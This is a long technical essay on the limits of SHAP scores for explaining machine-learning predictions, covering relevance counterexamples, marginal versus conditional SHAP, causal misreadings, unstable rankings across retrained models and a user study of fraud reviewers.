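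The mismatch has no upper limit. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give the first two rows the outputs $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, so the irrelevant feature scores $\alpha$ and the other feature scores 0. The table above uses $\alpha = 0.25$. With $\alpha = 100$, the irrelevant feature would score 100 for a prediction of 1. They also construct continuous models that have the same pair of scores and a limit on how steeply the output can change.

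### Four failures and their frequency

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines four ways in which scores can disagree with relevance, and all four occur in the four-row model. To find out how common they are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every function with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, except the two whose output never changes. That left 65,534 functions, each with 16 possible inputs.

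| Failure | Functions with at least one occurrence | Upper limit on the share of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| One prediction has both an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score and a relevant feature with a score of zero | 3.96% | 0.5% |

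The middle column overstates how common the failures are, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. The last column divides the number of occurrences that Marques-Silva and Huang found by the number of predictions, which gives an upper limit because one prediction may contain several occurrences. A wrong ranking therefore affects at most about a tenth of these predictions.

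In 1.9 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. One of these functions works like a burglar alarm that sounds if the system is armed and exactly one of three sensors is triggered. Suppose the system is armed and no sensor is triggered. The alarm is silent, and it would also be silent if the system were not armed, so arming is irrelevant. Each sensor scores −0.12, but arming scores 0.17 because it doubles the expected output, from 3/16 to 3/8, when nothing is known about the sensors.

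The score for arming is positive, so one could defend it as marking a push away from silence. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defense because arming plays no part in producing the silence or ending it. But an armed system is more likely to sound than one in an unknown state, and the score correctly reflects this.

Huang and Marques-Silva also checked two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningococcal disease and one for judging whether a fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7 per cent of all possible inputs to the medical tree and 16.8 per cent of those to the fruit tree, though many of these inputs may never occur in a real patient or fruit. In five decision diagrams, another type of model, this happened for 11.5 to 33.3 per cent of the inputs they tested.

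In one of the medical cases, the tree predicts the disease in a patient without petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Two minimal sets of features guarantee the prediction: age with area of residence, and age with the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, yet its score is −0.14, about three times the size of the scores for vomiting and area. A doctor could reasonably want to know that the absence of spots lowers the expected output, but she would be wrong to think that their presence would have changed the tree's diagnosis of this patient.

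### Whether importance must follow relevance

The case against SHAP can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. People use SHAP scores to judge how important each feature was to a prediction.
2. An irrelevant feature has no importance to the prediction, and a relevant feature has some.
3. For many models, some irrelevant features have non-zero scores and some relevant features have scores of zero.

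The conclusion is that SHAP scores misstate importance. The counterexamples prove the third premise, and the rankings in the medical literature support the first. The second is rarely stated. Létoffé and colleagues assume it when they define "misleading" scores as those that do not respect relevance. Under this definition, the counterexamples prove that SHAP misleads, but only in the sense that SHAP and relevance differ.

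Marques-Silva and Huang give reasons for tying importance to relevance. One is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. A sufficient set that includes an irrelevant feature remains sufficient without it, so a simpler explanation would leave the feature out. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that irrelevance is a demanding condition, since the feature has to be missing from every minimal sufficient set. Huang and Marques-Silva also note that the minimal changes that alter a prediction never involve irrelevant features. This largely restates the same fact, but it shows why an applicant looking for advice should care about relevance.

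They also test SHAP against an earlier claim. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. In the four-row model, $x_2$ has no influence on the output once $x_1$ is 1, yet it scores 0.25. The null-player axiom behind this claim is narrower. It gives zero only to a feature that never changes the value of a set it joins, and adding $x_2$ to the empty set raises the value from 0.75 to 1.25. The counterexample therefore refutes the informal wording but not Shapley's theorem.

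A defender of SHAP can answer that it measures average contribution, whereas relevance is about logical guarantees. Huang and Marques-Silva explain why the two differ. Once the known features are sufficient, the prediction can no longer change, so any further feature gets zero credit. All non-zero credit therefore comes from adding features to sets that are not yet sufficient. In the four-row model, $x_2$ gets credit only when $x_1$ is still unknown.

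Huang and Marques-Silva respond to this answer that it would "mystify" them if such scores had any meaning that did not mislead people. Their objection is fair for anyone who reads the scores as a ranking of what decided the case. But the score of 0.25 is still correct as an average, and it would be useful to someone who had to guess the output without knowing $x_1$. So the disagreement shows that the concept is "fundamentally flawed" only if the reader wanted to know which features guarantee the output.

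Relevance also ignores how much a feature changes the output and how often, which most people would count as part of importance. Suppose the earlier credit model, which adds 3 points for every year in the current job, also adds 0.001 points for every year at the current address. Changing either feature changes the output, so only the two together are sufficient to determine it, and both count equally as relevant.

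For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues count two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Which features are relevant can then depend on the tolerance. In the four-row model, only $x_1$ is relevant if the tolerance is below 0.5. From 0.5 up to 1.5, both features are relevant, because the outputs 1 and 1.5 count as the same and knowing $x_2$ alone is also sufficient. At 1.5 or more, all four outputs count as the same as the prediction, so neither feature is relevant. The SHAP scores are 0 and 0.25 at every tolerance.

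In the credit model, too, a relevant feature can score zero. An applicant who has been in her job for the average four years gets a zero for that feature. As with the tent function, the zero means that her value is average, not that the model ignored the feature.

Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence by He and Shaposhnik (2025), who point to SHAP's wide use and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and call for the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP to be reassessed. That seems right for conclusions that rest on a SHAP ranking alone. A conclusion that a later experiment confirmed would survive a flaw in the score, because the evidence for it is the experiment.

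### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues propose to keep the Shapley formula and replace the value function. A set of features gets the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature's corrected score is then the share of all feature orders in which adding it completes a sufficient set. Political scientists measure voters' power in much the same way, by how often a vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the four-row model, $x_1$ completes a sufficient set in both orders, so it scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. For the silent alarm, each sensor scores 1/3 and arming scores 0.

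These scores are zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones. An irrelevant feature never completes a sufficient set, because any sufficient set that contains it would be sufficient without it. A relevant feature belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and it completes that set whenever the set's other members, and no other features, come before it. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so there are no negative credits to cancel the positive ones. The scores also don't depend on how the classes are numbered, since they use only whether the output stays the same.

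However, the corrected scores lose much of the information in ordinary SHAP scores. In the credit model with a tolerance of zero, the job and the address each get 0.5, although one matters 3,000 times as much per year as the other. Corrected scores are also never negative, so they cannot show that a feature pulled the output down. At (1, 1), they are 0.5 and 0.5 for both Model A and Model B, so they distinguish the two models no better than SHAP scores do.

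Checking whether a set is sufficient can take a lot of computation, because it means confirming that no combination of values for the remaining features would change the output. Fast methods exist for decision trees and some other models. For complex models, the check is impractical, and nobody has a fast exact method for computing the corrected scores themselves.

Huang and Marques-Silva had argued in 2023 that no quick replacement was likely. Ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute for a certain class of logical circuits. If a score that respects relevance were equally quick, its non-zero values would quickly identify the relevant features of such a circuit. But deciding relevance in these circuits is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would also give one for a large group of other problems. No such method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

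Létoffé and colleagues therefore estimate the scores with a program called nuSHAP, which draws random orders of the features and, for complex models, tests sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. On ten tabular datasets, nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds on average, while the SHAP software took between almost zero and 28 seconds. On images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds and SHAP took 281. These times may make nuSHAP look faster than it is, because it reused the samples that SHAP had drawn.

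The shortcut also loses the guarantee that motivated the correction. A counterexample in the sample proves that a set is insufficient, but finding none doesn't prove that the set is sufficient. The problem is worst if the sample is the training data, which Létoffé and colleagues allow. If no other applicant in the data has an income of exactly 31,250, that income alone counts as sufficient, because no other row has the same income and a different prediction.

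They compared the two programs' rankings of the top five features with a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 for the handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues see "essentially no correlation", which is hard to reconcile with the iris result. Low overlap is to be expected from two scores with different definitions, and it can't show which ranking is more useful.

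### What a readable model adds

These small models are relevant to the claim that SHAP scores inherit the model's opacity. If a bank replaced a neural network with the four-row table, $x_1$ would still score zero at (1, 1). A readable model can therefore have misleading scores, and so can an additive one, as the example of the applicant with four years in her job shows.

SHAP estimates can also be inaccurate for small models. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six datasets with yes-or-no features and compared the SHAP software's ranking of the features with the ranking by exact Shapley values. The two rankings matched completely for only 113 of 3,200 inputs. Even one pair of features in the wrong order counted as a mismatch, but about 30 per cent of the inputs had more than eight such pairs.

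Someone who has the four-row table can catch the mistake by looking up the rule. Nobody can do this with an opaque model, and an applicant who receives only the scores can't do it even if the bank's model is simple.

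## Scores as causes of the model's output

A refused applicant who sees a high SHAP score for debt may conclude that her debt caused the refusal. She could mean that the debt figure on her form raised the model's output, or that debt makes people more likely to default. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a model trained on a skewed sample of old loans might raise its output for a kind of debt that has no effect on repayment.

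Anyone with access to a model can change an input and run the model again to see how the output changes. Marginal and conditional SHAP can still assign a feature different effects on that output, because they remove the feature in different ways.

### Credit for an unused feature

In a simpler version of the earlier example with two debt reports, each agency reports only 1 if an applicant has an unpaid debt and 0 if not. Half of all applicants have one, and the two reports always agree. The model outputs the first report, $f = x_1$, and never uses the second. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this function in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue that conditional SHAP measures the wrong thing.

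For an applicant with a debt, the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1.

| Known features | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where $x_2$ alone is known. There, marginal SHAP draws the first report from all applicants, half of whom have a debt, while conditional SHAP draws it only from applicants whose second report is 1, and their first report is always 1 too.

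With marginal SHAP, $x_2$ adds nothing in either order, so $x_1$ scores 0.5 and $x_2$ scores 0. With conditional SHAP, the two reports split the credit equally, as in the earlier version, so each scores 0.25 even though the model ignores $x_2$.

This doesn't break the null-player axiom, because learning $x_2$ alone changes the conditional value from 0.5 to 1. Janzing and colleagues reply that people want to know what the model depends on, not what the value function depends on. A non-zero conditional score doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

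An exact, non-zero marginal score shows that the model uses the feature, but the score can also be zero for a feature the model uses, as in the earlier model $x_1 - 2x_1x_2$.

### Removing a feature as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues rely on a distinction from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation. Observing that the second report is 1 tells us that the first is 1 as well. Setting the second report to 1 by typing it into the form tells us nothing about the first. Pearl writes "do" for setting a value:

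$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_2 = 1] = 1 \qquad \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(X_2 = 1)] = 0.5$$

For any set of features $S$, fixing their values in this way and leaving the others alone gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$$

The right-hand side is the value function of marginal SHAP. The remaining features keep their correlations with one another but lose their correlations with the features in $S$.

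Janzing and colleagues separate the applicant's real circumstances from the numbers that enter the model. This answers the objection that two reports of the same debt can't be changed independently. Paying off the debt would change both reports, but an analyst can edit one entry on the form and leave the other as it is. Because the intervention changes only entries, the analyst needs no theory of how debts, incomes and jobs affect each other. For the same reason, it can show that an entry causes the model's output, but not that the applicant's real circumstances do.

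If Janzing and colleagues are right, the marginal version that Lundberg and Lee used as a shortcut was correct from the start, and work on better estimates of the conditional version moved SHAP away from the correct quantity.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of people's movements. They took the correct score for each feature to be its weight times its distance from its average, which is exactly the marginal score of a linear model. The marginal scores came closer to this standard, but the test measures how far conditional scores differ from marginal ones, so it can't show which version is right.

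Even a marginal score averages the effects of several interventions rather than measuring the effect of one. Sarpong and Commey describe marginal SHAP as showing how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. That holds for additive models, but not for the earlier example of the two cards. Drawing the first card afresh while the second stays at 1 lowers the expected output by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. The card's score is 0.375 because SHAP averages this effect with the effect of drawing the first card afresh when the second is unknown.

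### Inputs that never occur

To find the value of $x_2$ alone, marginal SHAP has to run the model on (0, 1), even though no applicant has a debt at only one agency. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the other two. If those are 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but marginal SHAP will combine the 2 and the 3 with almost any other number. The model was not trained on such inputs, yet its outputs for them affect the scores.

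The debt example shows how large this effect can be. The four models below all output 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), so their outputs match for every real applicant.

| Model | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Marginal scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_1 \times x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
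| $x_1$, but 5 for (0, 1) | 1 | 5 | −0.75, 1.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In the last row, one odd output for an applicant who can't exist makes the first report appear to help the applicant. A dishonest developer could exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

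This trick doesn't affect exact conditional scores, because they depend only on inputs that can occur. For the same reason, they can't show which report the model uses. Any other method that runs the model only on real applicants has the same limit, because all four models give the same outputs for those applicants. Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise that intervenes on features but keeps to combinations close to the data. It wouldn't help here, because no such combination separates the two reports.

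Asking which of two identical features caused the output means asking what the model would output if they differed, which requires an impossible input. Marginal SHAP's use of such inputs is therefore not simply a defect. Most correlated features, however, differ in some real cases, and the model's outputs for those cases are better evidence than its outputs for cases that never arise.

### What conditional SHAP can detect

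Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland defended the conditional version of SHAP for risk management, arguing that running a model on inputs that never occur in the data can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

A lender that drops race from its model can still discriminate by using neighbourhood as a proxy, as American lenders once did by refusing loans in certain districts. Marginal SHAP gives race a score of zero because the model doesn't use it, but conditional SHAP can give race a non-zero score if race helps to predict the features the model does use. Kumar and colleagues attribute to Adler and others the view that a feature can influence a model indirectly, through the information other features carry about it.

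In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the effect using health records for 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not among the inputs, but conditional SHAP gave it a nonzero score once they added it to the list of features to explain, and the other features' scores became relatively smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could expose a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, though they admit that an ordinary check of correlations could find this too. A conditional score for race would give an auditor a reason to investigate, but it would not show that the model relies on the part of the neighbourhood data that reveals race.

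The conditional version is also much harder to compute. With $d$ features, it requires the distribution of the missing features for each of $2^d$ sets of known ones, and there is rarely enough data to estimate them all. TreeSHAP has a faster method that estimates the conditional averages from the number of training cases in each leaf. Kumar and colleagues point out that the trees contain no information about features outside the model, so this method always gives an unused feature a score of zero. For a tree that splits only on $x_1$, it would give the two debt reports scores of 0.5 and 0, the same as marginal SHAP.

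### Asking about the model or the data

Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the question, because marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data".

Marginal and conditional scores differ for $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, where every feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At (1, 1, 1), the marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the expected value of one is 0.8 when the other is 1, and their conditional scores are 2.4 and 2.6. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5, even though the features' weights in the model are still 2 and 3.

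Chen and colleagues used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, as their example of a question about a model. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their marginal scores and, separately, by their conditional scores. They then set up to ten features to their average values in the order of each ranking. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal score. The result still confirms that some steps in the conditional ranking change features that the model barely uses.

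Their test for questions about the data used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They then fitted a LASSO, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and give the rest a weight of zero. If it keeps a gene that played no part in the response and drops a correlated one that did, marginal SHAP gives the dropped gene no credit, while conditional SHAP gives it some. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, and both rankings did better than chance.

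Changing the model could give a similar benefit to using conditional scores. An Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, let marginal SHAP recover more of the 40 genes than it had with the LASSO. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

Their rule is a good answer to Janzing and colleagues, who were right about the question they asked but not about every use of SHAP. But "true to the data" overstates what conditional scores show. They still explain the model's output, and a gene can get credit just because it correlates with one that the model happened to keep. That may be good enough for a researcher choosing which genes to test next, but not for claiming that the model used a particular gene.

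### Adding a redundant feature

Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with features A and B, then add C, an exact copy of B. The scores change, even though the model's outputs for real cases stay the same and so does the value of each set of known features, since knowing C is the same as knowing B.

Suppose that A and B are the two cards from the earlier example, which score 0.375 each when both show 1. With C listed too, A comes first in a third of the orders and adds 0.25. In the other two-thirds it comes after B or C and adds 0.5:

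$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.25) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.5) \approx 0.417$$

B gets 0.25 when it comes first, 0.5 when it comes after A but before C, and nothing once C is known:

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.25) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.5) \approx 0.167$$

C gets the same as B. One might have expected B and C to share B's old score of 0.375, but together they get only 0.333, and A gains the difference. A used to tie with B and now scores two and a half times as much. (If the model were additive and A were independent of B, then B and C would simply split B's old score.)

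Kumar and colleagues point out that if a harmless-looking feature C perfectly matches a sensitive feature B, two auditors who list different features will report different scores for the same model. Marginal SHAP avoids this problem when the model ignores C, because an unused feature scores zero and doesn't change the other scores.

Frye and others propose a repair that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, then C always comes after B and scores zero. Kumar and colleagues write that A and B then keep their original scores, but this is not true for the two cards. If the three permitted orders count equally, A still scores 0.417 and B scores 0.333. Kumar and colleagues object to the repair for another reason, which is that the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about causes.

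Their last mathematical objection applies to both versions of SHAP. If a model multiplies independent features that each have an average of zero, its expected output is zero whenever even one feature is unknown. SHAP therefore splits the prediction equally, whatever the features' values. For values of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature scores about 6.7. Yet raising the 1 to 2 would add 20 to the output, while raising the 10 to 11 would add only 2.

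Kumar and colleagues present this equal split as a drawback of the linearity axiom, but symmetry and efficiency alone already force it. The split is defensible, because replacing any of the three values with its average of zero would reduce the prediction to zero. It misleads only readers who take equal scores to mean that the prediction is equally sensitive to a small change in each value. Kumar and colleagues conclude from these problems, and from a separate study of what people want from explanations, that Shapley values do not suit feature importance in general.

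### Whether the choice affects people's decisions

Much of this dispute would matter less in practice if people made the same decisions with either version. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. They compared eight versions of SHAP on logistic regressions and LightGBM, a tree method, using five datasets: one on card fraud, two on credit, one on income and one on risks in pregnancy.

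The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews. Each review showed the model's risk score and the case's data, usually with short written reasons and a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP scores. The version of SHAP varied at random, and some reviews had no explanation. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

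The table gives odds ratios for five of the eight versions. For correct decisions and confidence, a value of 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, it means no difference from the average explanation.

| Version | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Clear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
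| Fixed baseline, average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Fixed baseline, zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

Joint-marginal SHAP fills in every missing feature separately, so it breaks even the correlations among the missing ones. Participants found it the clearest, although its inputs are even less realistic than those of marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP raised confidence the most. No version had a statistically reliable effect on accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the choice of version affects how people feel about a decision more than how well they decide.

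The study could have missed a moderate improvement or decline in accuracy, because its standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.4 for conditional SHAP. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, although two-thirds of all participants already knew about Shapley values.

The comparison is also flawed because participants often saw poor estimates of the conditional scores. To produce scores quickly, the team trained neural networks to predict them. For marginal SHAP, the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 80 per cent of the time on average. For conditional SHAP, the figure was only 63 per cent.

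Participants also did not have to work out what caused the model's output. They judged whether a case was risky, which someone can do well while misunderstanding the model. The study gives no reason to think the two versions are interchangeable for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose the bank trains its model twice on the debt data and gets $x_1$ the first time and $x_2$ the second. The models are equally accurate, but their marginal scores at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, build a general theorem on this kind of disagreement. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as their average absolute SHAP scores, and defines three properties:

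- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature more importance.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives more importance to the first and another that gives more to the second. Under that assumption, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

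The proof is correct but shows little beyond its assumption, since no single ranking can match two models that disagree. The important question is how often trained models disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that they must disagree when two features are interchangeable, because swapping the features' roles in a model yields another model that is just as accurate. Their argument requires the two features to have the same relation to the outcome and to all other features, which is rarely exactly true of real features. It also requires that training favour neither feature and not produce exact ties, and they concede that their argument for ruling out ties is informal.

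The evidence comes from 20 tree models trained on each of 77 public datasets, with only the random seed changed. A dataset counted as unstable if correlated features changed places in more than 10 per cent of its models, and 68 per cent of the datasets were unstable.

Switching to conditional SHAP helps when two features are exact copies, because they always get equal scores, although the paper claims that switching doesn't help when features have equal effects. If the features in the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ are instead normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the conditional scores at (1, 1) are 0.55 and 0.45 for one model and the reverse for the other, compared with 1 and 0 for marginal SHAP. The order still flips between the models, but the gap is far smaller. The paper's experiment doesn't test its claim, because it used the standard software's interventional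 mode, which computes marginal scores. The paper acknowledges that this mode is not a definitive test of the conditional version.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, is inconsistent in places. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and slightly different effects, one table shows the order flipping in 48 per cent of comparisons, while another shows zero for the same difference in effects. The survey's chance of detecting a 10 per cent flip rate is given as 32 per cent in one place and about 60 per cent in another.

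Caraker and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to check 305 theorems, most of which AI agents wrote in a single session. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real models satisfy those assumptions. Readers can check the four-line proof themselves, but the percentages need an independent test.

Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP computes the right values for each model, and that a bank with one fixed model has one fixed ranking of features. The problem arises when someone expects that ranking to stay the same after retraining.

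One remedy is to train many models, average their absolute SHAP scores and accept ties between features. On simulated data, averaging 25 models cut the rate at which correlated features swapped ranks from 16–19 per cent to 3–4 per cent. The rate can fall more slowly, and for one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset it was still about 30 per cent with 25 models.

Averaging the marginal scores across the bank's two models gives each debt report 0.25, the same as the conditional scores for either model alone. That is a fair summary of what the data support, since they give no reason to prefer either report. But only one model refused the applicant. If that model uses the first report, correcting the second agency's record would not change its prediction for her.

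## Scores as causes in the world

Paying off the debt would clear both agencies' records and lower the model's estimate of her risk, but it might not make her any more likely to repay the new loan. Training rewards a model for matching past outcomes, so the model can use anything that tends to accompany default, whether or not it causes default. Its SHAP scores describe the correlations it uses.

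Suppose that people who lose their jobs often run up card debt and miss loan payments. Card debt would then predict default even without causing it, and the predictions would stay good as long as new applicants resembled the old ones. But if a charity paid off unemployed applicants' card debts, their predicted risk would fall even though they were still out of work.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

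Job loss is a confounder in this example because it causes both the feature (card debt) and the outcome (default). Comparing only people with the same job history would remove the misleading link.

A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. If a training course raises people's income, and a higher income helps them repay, then income is a mediator between the course and repayment. Comparing only people with the same income would hide the benefit of the course.

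A collider is a common effect of two things. For example, diabetes and a large breakfast both raise a blood glucose reading. Breakfast may have nothing to do with who has diabetes, but among people with the same high reading, those who ate little are more likely to have it. Comparing only people with the same reading therefore creates a link that doesn't exist in the population.

To estimate a causal effect, an analyst should usually adjust for confounders but not for mediators or colliders. A predictive model uses all its features together, whichever of these roles they play.

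### A customer-retention model

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, show the consequences with 10,000 simulated customers of a subscription business. The article is part of the SHAP project's documentation, and Lundberg is a co-author. They trained XGBoost on eight features to predict whether a customer would renew. Renewal also depends on how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has run into, but the model is not given either factor. Because the team wrote the code that generates the customers, they know every true effect.

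| Feature | True effect on renewal | Trend in SHAP scores as the feature rises | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Slightly positive | Falling | Customers who need the product less get larger discounts |
| Ad spend | None | Rising | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades |
| Bugs reported | None | Rising | Customers who need and use the product more report more bugs |
| Sales calls | Positive | Rising too little | Interactions with the customer carry part of the effect |
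| Economy | Positive | Rising about correctly | None |

Discount, ad spend and bugs reported have the highest overall SHAP importance. A manager who treated this ranking as a list of causes would cut discounts, buy advertising that has no effect and welcome bug reports.

In the code, going from no discount to the maximum of 50 per cent adds 0.175 to the log-odds of renewal, while one extra unit of product need, roughly a standard deviation, directly adds 1.26. The discount looks harmful because XGBoost has no data on need and uses a large discount as a sign that need is low. This improves its forecasts as long as the sales staff keep choosing discounts in the same way. If the company abolished discounts because of the scores, low-need customers would still have low need and would lose a small incentive to renew.

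The score for ad spend is misleading even without a hidden factor. In the simulation, ad spend is almost a copy of monthly usage, with an extra amount for customers who upgraded recently. Usage and recent upgrades both make renewal more likely. XGBoost favours simple models, so it tends to use ad spend, which combines the two.

The difficulty with sales calls is that part of their effect passes through a mediator, interactions. In the simulation's code, each call adds 0.035 to the log-odds directly, another 0.105 through the extra interaction it creates, and about 0.126 by making the customer need the product more. If the model includes interactions as a feature, its SHAP scores attribute much of the calls' effect to interactions. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP scores came closer to the true effect. This works because the simulation assigns calls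 at random, as it does the state of the economy, so neither has a confounder.

### Double machine learning

For ad spend, Dillon and colleagues recommend double machine learning, a method for estimating a causal effect when the data include all the confounders:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same features.
3. Test whether the part of ad spend that the first model fails to predict is related to the part of renewal that the second fails to predict.

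If advertising works, customers who saw more of it than their usage and upgrades predict should also renew more than expected. The test correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

The same procedure fails for discounts, estimating a large negative effect because it cannot adjust for an unmeasured need. The SHAP software can also draw a chart that groups features carrying overlapping information about the outcome. For ad spend, the chart correctly showed that usage and the last upgrade were features to adjust for. But it showed discounts and reported bugs as fairly independent of the other measured features, so it did not reveal that both have hidden confounders.

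When a feature's role is unclear, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to adjust for it, because missing a confounder tends to create a false effect, whereas an unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split a real one. Colliders are an exception, since adjusting for the glucose reading creates a false link between breakfast and diabetes.

### High scores without causation

Ranking features by Shapley value can mislead readers about causes even when the data contain every relevant feature. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, prove this for Shapley values that divide a model's overall accuracy, rather than one prediction, among its features. They define the value of a set of features as the accuracy of the best model that uses only that set.

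Their first example is like a pair of exams, S and T. Three independent abilities, A, B and C, contribute equally to the result of T, along with luck. S depends on the same abilities and on separate luck, and neither exam affects the other. The table shows how much of the variation in T a linear model can explain ($R^2$), with and without the result of S.

| Abilities already known | Without S | With S | Gain from S |
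|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.583 | 0.333 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| All three | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

S is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the four gains, 0.255. Each ability gets only 0.165. S therefore ranks above all three causes, even though it causes nothing and a model that includes the causes can predict just as well without it.

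Marginal SHAP would avoid this mistake with the best model, because that model gives S a weight of zero. But this requires measurements of all three abilities. A school with only exam results would have to predict T from S, and S would get all the credit under any version of SHAP.

In their second example, C causes A and B, which in turn cause T. T is usually 1 if A and B match, so this is a noisy version of Model A from earlier. A alone predicts T correctly 52.5 per cent of the time, C alone about 82 per cent, and A and B together 90 per cent. A and B have Shapley values of 0.090 each, and C has 0.219, which is more than the two combined. C does cause T, but only indirectly, so one can't pick out the direct causes by taking the highest scores.

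Ma and Tourani assume a causal network with no hidden common causes and no effects that exactly cancel. In such a network, a feature that has a positive gain for every possible set is either a direct cause or a direct effect of the outcome, and a single gain of zero rules out both. The zero in the last row of the table therefore shows that S has no direct link to T, which an analyst could not tell from the average of 0.255. Even the full list of gains is not enough to tell whether a directly linked feature is a cause or an effect. With real data, an analyst would also have to decide whether a small estimated gain is really zero.

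Ma and Tourani acknowledge that their examples only prove that such rankings can occur. They leave open how often they do.

### Importance that depends on another feature

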